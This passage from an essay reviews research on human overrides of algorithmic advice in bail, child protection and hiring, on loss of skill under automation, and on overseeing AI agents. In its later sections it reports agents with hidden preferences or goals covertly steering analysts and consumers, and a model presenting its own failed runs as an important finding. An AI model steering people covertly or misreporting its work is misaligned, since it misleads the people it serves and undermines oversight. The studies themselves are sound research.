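The missing outcomes also make it hard to score an algorithm. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 10 of them miss a court date or commit a new crime, which researchers call misconduct. An algorithm would also have released 70 people, but only 55 of them are people the judge released. If 6 of those 55 committed misconduct, the algorithm's total could be anything from 6 to 21, because the judge detained the other 15 and no one knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's releases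 might therefore have led to less misconduct than the judge's, or about twice as much.

Researchers get around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, showing the algorithm's advice in a random half of cases, or finding records that cover everyone, whatever the official decided.

### Predicted gains from replacing bail judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as detained. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them all. If misconduct was less common among them than among the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to detain.

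In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions, partly by using the random assignment of judges. In their simulations, an algorithm that replaced the judges could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

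These figures are for an algorithm that makes the decisions itself. Courts that adopted risk scores generally gave them to judges as advice, and the judges kept final authority.

### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It gave points for facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. The state recommended an alternative to jail or prison for those who scored below a cut-off, which it had chosen to cover the lowest-risk quarter.

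Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the recommendation affected sentences by comparing offenders just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges still used a great deal of discretion, giving an alternative sentence to only 44% of the people for whom the state recommended one.

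Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's overall effect by comparing eligible offenders with ineligible ones, before and after 2002. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone, including people who spent part of that time in prison, so no outcomes were missing. The score did not reduce the use of jail and prison, and they found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use it less over time.

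One reason is that judges were lenient towards young people. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason to blame offenders less. After the score was introduced, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders'. It would have risen by about 15 if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. In the final version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

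Researchers who assume that judges care only about future crime would count this leniency as poor prediction. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, overestimated judges' mistakes. The score may also have given judges little useful information, since even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

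### Which judges improved on the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. The judges are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so other goals are a weaker justification for these overrides.

The researchers had to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone below a given risk score, which they did by comparing judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see about 14%.

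They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient, but when the release rates are equal, any difference in misconduct reflects skill at choosing whom to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. This is largely as Meehl predicted, but the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

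The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants whose recorded facts were similar. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, much like Dawes's models of the judge. The better judges did better than the models of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else the weaker judges considered was mostly noise.

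In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

### A trial with one judge

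*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided 1,891 cases and saw a risk assessment's recommendation in about half of them. In each case, the judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a promise to return. The assessment used the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history.

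Random assignment lets researchers measure a change in the number of mistakes without knowing the total. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 700, of whom 560 behave well and 140 commit misconduct. With it, the judge again releases 700, of whom 580 behave well and 120 commit misconduct. The two groups contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so releasing 20 more of them means requiring bail from 20 fewer. The judge has also released 20 fewer people who commit misconduct. The recommendation has therefore prevented 40 mistakes.

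In the actual trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, compared with 69.9% without seeing it. But seeing it made no significant difference to the number of mistakes, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

No defendant's bail depended on the assessment alone, so its accuracy is harder to measure. The table shows the cases the judge decided without seeing the recommendation.

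| | Assessment recommended release | Assessment recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released the defendant | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Only the 284 cases where the judge and the assessment disagreed matter for the comparison. In 195 of them the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known. About 5% of all the defendants committed a new violent crime. If the rate among these 195 was as high as 10%, the assessment would have been right about roughly 20 of them and wrong about 175. Nobody knows what the other 89 would have done without bail. Even if the assessment was right about all of them, it would still have made at least 66 more mistakes than the judge.

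The researchers' own, more precise bounds also show that the assessment alone would have made more mistakes than the judge on violent crime and would have required bail needlessly more often. But this comparison gives equal weight to a needless bail requirement and a missed violent crime. The judge is clearly better only if a needless requirement is at least 35% as bad as a missed violent crime. Many people would choose a lower figure, and then the data don't settle whether the judge or the assessment is better. The paper also reports that a large language model did worse than the judge, but that model is now old.

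This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than an algorithm. The Dane County judge may be one of the exceptions. Part of the assessment's poor result also comes from its stricter threshold, since it recommended bail in 36% of the cases in the table and the judge required it in 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at equal release rates.

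In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on bail and sentencing and concludes that AI advice has so far had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions. The large gains in the simulations have not appeared in courts where judges keep final authority.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Overrides have worked better in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a screening tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. When the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

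For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, making some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently recognised real risks that the displayed score understated.

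They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those it marked by mistake. Not all of the investigations in the second group were necessarily errors, because a family with a slightly lower score might still have needed a visit.

The workers could correct the effects of a fault without suspecting there was one. They had the details of the call, could look up the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who judged the call on its merits would often have reached the right answer whatever the tool showed. The Greek teachers also had the evidence but left much of the error in place, so having the evidence is not always enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that workers who start after a tool is introduced might not do as well.

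The study compares workers' decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, which is only a prediction. It shows that people can limit the damage from a faulty tool, but it does not show that they improve on a tool that works properly.

### Black and white families

Critics feared that the Allegheny tool would increase racial disparities, because it learned from the records of an agency that already investigated Black families more often. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that design choices in such a tool can amount to policy decisions. For example, the tool shows the highest score of any child in the report, which tends to give larger families higher scores.

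De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported that the racial gap in the share of children with open cases had narrowed because the agency had opened more cases for white children.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the most thorough study. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Most of that gap remained among children with the same estimated risk of future maltreatment. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the gap in how often the agency removed children from their homes, reducing it by 1.7 points. The changes were mostly in high-risk reports, where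 investigation was the default.

They estimate that mistakes fell for both groups, but they judged mistakes by later removals, which the agency also decides. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent study would be useful.

The tool alone might have done worse. An Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center describes an estimate that, at a similar overall rate of investigation, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. Workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Rittenhouse and colleagues object that using the tool alone is a purely theoretical scenario because nobody designed it to work without supervision. But judging what the workers add requires considering that scenario.

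### A trial that counted injuries

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Teams of social workers could see the score for some families but not for others, in a sample of 4,681. The researchers measured harm from hospital records, which show injuries to children whether or not anyone investigated the family.

Access to the tool reduced hospital visits for injuries by 29%, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes show that they paid more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody, which the score did not cover. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new.

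This is a clear gain over people alone. The comparison with the algorithm alone is less certain. The algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result it could have achieved. The teams with the tool compared well with this estimate, but because the estimate was imprecise, complementarity is plausible and not yet established.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

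Hiring data is also missing outcomes, because employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating but could hire whoever they preferred.

Half of the workers who left had stayed no more than 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay longer. They introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers estimate that it increased the time new workers stayed by about 25%.

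Managers made an exception when they hired someone with a lower rating and passed over someone with a higher one. The researchers counted these exceptions and divided by the largest number possible. Suppose four green applicants and two lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant is hired ahead of three green ones, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made eight, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

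Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, with stays 6–7% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate. These managers might have been choosing faster workers who left sooner, but the available output data showed no sign of this.

Another possibility is that the green applicants managers passed over were unusually weak. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Greens in this position stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

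The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned down an offer. The study also compares managers who made more exceptions with those who made fewer, so it doesn't show that a firm should ban exceptions altogether. In more complex jobs, a manager might learn more from an interview.

### Why overrides help in some places and hurt in others

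The decision-makers in all these studies had information that the algorithm lacked, but such information helps only if it is relevant. A call worker hears the allegation, which is direct evidence about what is happening to the child now. Recruiters and bail judges predict behaviour months ahead, often from impressions. The better bail judges relied on facts that plausibly affect whether someone returns to court, such as addiction or lack of money.

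Feedback should help people learn which facts matter, but these jobs provide little of it. A judge learns about some of the people she wrongly releases but never about those she needlessly detains. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Allegheny's call workers didn't learn what happened to families either, yet they compensated for many of the wrong scores, perhaps because the evidence in a call needs less interpretation.

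Incentives can also change how people use advice without making them better at judging it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges would face less blame for a mistake. Elections can have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

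Some overrides serve a goal that the score omits. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders may have known that these offenders were likely to reoffend. Whether their leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of sentencing. The managers in the hiring study cannot justify their overrides this way if the workers hired as exceptions left sooner and were no more productive.

A court or employer could therefore restrict overrides only for the people who use them badly, but it would first have to identify them. The better bail judges were similar to the others in years of experience and political affiliation, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would need each judge's record over many cases and a way to account for unobserved outcomes.

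## Does human judgement hold up as AI does more of the work?

Most of the doctors, judges and caseworkers studied so far learned their jobs without AI. Allegheny County's call workers, for example, learned theirs before the screening tool existed, though their successors will learn with its score on the screen. The studies' results may not hold for people who have worked with AI for years, or for systems that do most of a job by themselves.

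### Less practice and harder cases

Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. People are poor at watching for long periods, as Fitts's group had concluded. Taking over needs more skill than the routine work did, because the situation is unusual and often urgent. But the machine now does the routine work that kept the operator in practice.

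Bainbridge thought that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills they had gained by running it by hand, but that later operators could not. She concluded that automation increases the need for training. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would get the least practice. Her remedies included simulators and a short period of manual control in each shift.

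The caseworker who reads only the 30 hospital files each day still gets plenty of practice at difficult cases. But she no longer sees ordinary files, which taught her what a normal claim looks like. If the office sends her some ordinary files at random to check the AI, they will also keep her familiar with normal claims.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the deeper skills needed both to write code and to criticise it. Others said they were learning faster and taking on work they would once have avoided. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. These are people's impressions of their own skills, which nobody tested.

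### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, counting how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

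| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

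The last row of the table is a reason for caution because the doctors using AI here found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, whereas in randomised trials this kind of AI has usually raised detection. The doctors may have lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or something else, such as a change in the patients, may have reduced detection in both groups. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed to the workload. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and tired doctors miss more. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

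Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may still have been able to spot adenomas but looked less carefully because they were used to the marks on the screen. A hospital would need to know which had happened, since a careless habit might disappear after a week without the AI, while doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. A group of hospitals could find out more by introducing the AI at randomly chosen sites first and measuring unaided detection at all of them for several years.

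### When people learn from AI

Evidence from the board game Go suggests that human judgement can also improve. Programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017, and professionals began to study with these programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then improved after the programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

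The players made these moves without a computer's help, so their own skill had improved. Some of the improvement may come from memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest gains early in the game, when players can repeat sequences they learned at home. Players also score higher under the rating method when they imitate a program, though imitating a much stronger player is a reasonable way to get better.

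Go players consult the program after a game and then play the next one without it, whereas the Polish doctors used theirs during the work. A randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), suggests that this difference matters. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Students who used it scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam as students without AI.

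The two chatbots used the same model, so the harm came from the way students used it. An employer can therefore do something about loss of skill, but the protective design takes more effort from the user, and a busy office has less reason than a school to require that effort. The students were also learning something new, so their results don't show whether experts forget what they already know. The colonoscopy study is still the most direct evidence on that question.

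### Fifty analysts and an agent with a preference

In these studies, the AI gave an answer or a mark on a screen, and the person could see that there was a decision to make. An AI agent carries out a long task by itself, making many small choices and bringing only some of them to a person. Anthropic describes users of Claude Code, its programming agent, as deciding what to build while the agent decides how to build it, but the choice of method can determine the result.

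Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested who makes such choices. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five choices they faced:

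| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

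A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every participant and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. No participant guessed that the agent had an assigned preference.

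The choices were defensible, but they could still do harm. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, explains that the cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%. Suppose that half the farms are large and grow 80% of the crop, and that the service raises output by 2% on large farms and 6% on small ones. The average gain is 4% if every farm counts equally, which meets the board's target, but 2.8% if farms are weighted by production, which falls short.

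On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Put another way, they chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative. The difference of 72 percentage points is the effect of the coin flip. The researchers had registered four such comparisons:

| What participants did | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
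|---|---|---|
| Chose a particular analytical option | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoned a position they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Made a particular final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Made a recommendation that didn't fit their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. By the usual standard of 0.05, the last two results are inconclusive. The agent may still have had a direct effect on recommendations, since a sample of only 50 people could be too small to detect it.

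The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the four choices that produced the estimate. Its assigned preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure.

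Much of the 86% may not involve anyone changing their mind. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position on 77% of the choices, and many participants probably had no view yet. On 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The second row of the table is therefore more striking than the first, because it shows that 60% switched when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed.

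Participants' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This need not be dishonest, because someone who hears a good argument for measuring yield per hectare will naturally repeat it without saying where it came from. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents, whose valuations followed listing prices that researchers had manipulated. Students influenced by the same prices admitted it, while the professionals largely denied it and credited their own judgement. Interviewing staff is therefore a poor way to find out how much they rely on AI.

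The trial has several limits. The agent had instructions to favour particular options, the trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Still, random assignment makes an effect of 72 points hard to attribute to other causes. Ordinary agents also favour some options without being told to. With no such instruction, the agent in the trial made the same five choices in 91% of test runs.

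The participants seem to have done better work with AI than they would have without it. According to IT之家, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Another Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), reports that the comparison group had 11 people, who apparently chose to work without AI. That makes the group a weak baseline, but an agent could well improve the quality of an analysis while also determining which analysis people do.

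### Influence when neither answer is wrong

Herdagdelen and colleagues measured how much the agent influenced the analysts' choices, which requires only that the agent's preference vary at random. Neither option was wrong on these choices, so following the agent would not have been over-reliance, even if the analysts had done it every time. There were also no agent mistakes to correct, so corrections could not be counted as they can be when an office handles benefit claims.

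An experiment can measure both an AI's influence and the errors it causes if one option is worse by design. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. Their 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds of participants preferring one by a factor of roughly five to eight. Most of the people affected did not notice their over-reliance. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral one.

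When both options are defensible, following the agent may be sensible. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms loses nothing by accepting a reasoned suggestion. Any harm falls on readers who take the analyst's signature on the report as evidence of a separate judgement.

The problem grows when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose ten teams study similar services, and each is equally likely to choose either of two ways of weighting farms. The chance that all ten choose the same one is 1 in 512, or 0.2%. If they all use an agent that favours equal weights and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance that all ten choose equal weights is 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. A reader who found that all ten reports agreed would think the method well supported, although they agreed because of one model's tendency. This is another form of error correlation, among analysts who would once have made different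 choices.

An agent could ask for the analyst's view first, or make the best case for each option. The experiments on cognitive forcing suggest that asking first would help only modestly, since physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer still changed correct answers to match it. Turner would have analysts explain how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. This used to be tedious, but an agent could run all 16 analyses produced by four choices with two options each. The board would then see that the answer depends on whether it cares about the average farm or the average tonne of grain, which the board should decide rather than the analyst or the agent.

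### More output than anyone can read

Checking every choice an agent makes would take more time than most people have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the report's estimates by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

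| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading covers about 6.4 million words. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through 2.4% of them. If the engineer picked passages at random, they would notice at most 2.4% of the faults.

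People don't need to read everything an agent produces, since much of it is intermediate work that nobody will use. Managers don't read every email their staff write either, but they rely on staff to raise the right problems, and agents seem to be bad at this. One engineer, quoted by Hochstein, compared agents to small children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a cut finger. The choices in the farming trial would be easy to miss because none of them looked like a problem.

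Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Anthropic concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck. That follows only if the waiting matters, and an idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer. A company that sees the delay as waste will still be tempted to remove it by asking people less often. Staff have also begun to manage agents instead of doing the work themselves. This management, which includes having one agent review another's output, grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions.

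Delegating more work to an AI agent can increase output but lower its quality. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and so finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, and 20 people are too few to separate the effect of delegating from that of expertise. But the tradeoff between output and quality is familiar, and an employer who counts only finished tasks would reward people who are more likely to produce invalid solutions.

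### Work that people still have to correct

If agents' work were as good as an expert's, it would matter less that people can't check it all. The research group Epoch AI tests how good agents are at tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they apply to one another's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

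A score of 82% means that the work meets 82% of a task's requirements, but less than 82% of the job may be done, because the easy requirements may come first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the summary might have believed it, because seeing the mistake required knowing how such an experiment can go wrong.

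The November models also rated their own output above better human work. That is a problem for any company that hopes to save its staff's attention by having agents review other agents' work, though a model might judge another model's work more fairly than its own. For now, a person at Epoch has to identify the better version.

This is evidence that people still contribute, but not that they always will. The test covered few tasks at one small organisation, whose staff graded work against their own taste. It also didn't measure how well the staff do with the models' help, so it can't show complementarity. Models can reach the standard on some tasks, and each such improvement leaves people fewer mistakes to correct. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated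 that step.

People learned to recognise good work partly by doing simple tasks, and fewer are now being hired to do them. The share of junior staff in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hiring managers there increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. This is Bainbridge's problem of the second generation. One company's hiring can't show how widespread the problem is, particularly since Anthropic may simply be recruiting people trained elsewhere.

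Some people already limit their use of AI to protect their own training. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, describes an early-career biologist who does so while learning skills they hope to teach to students.
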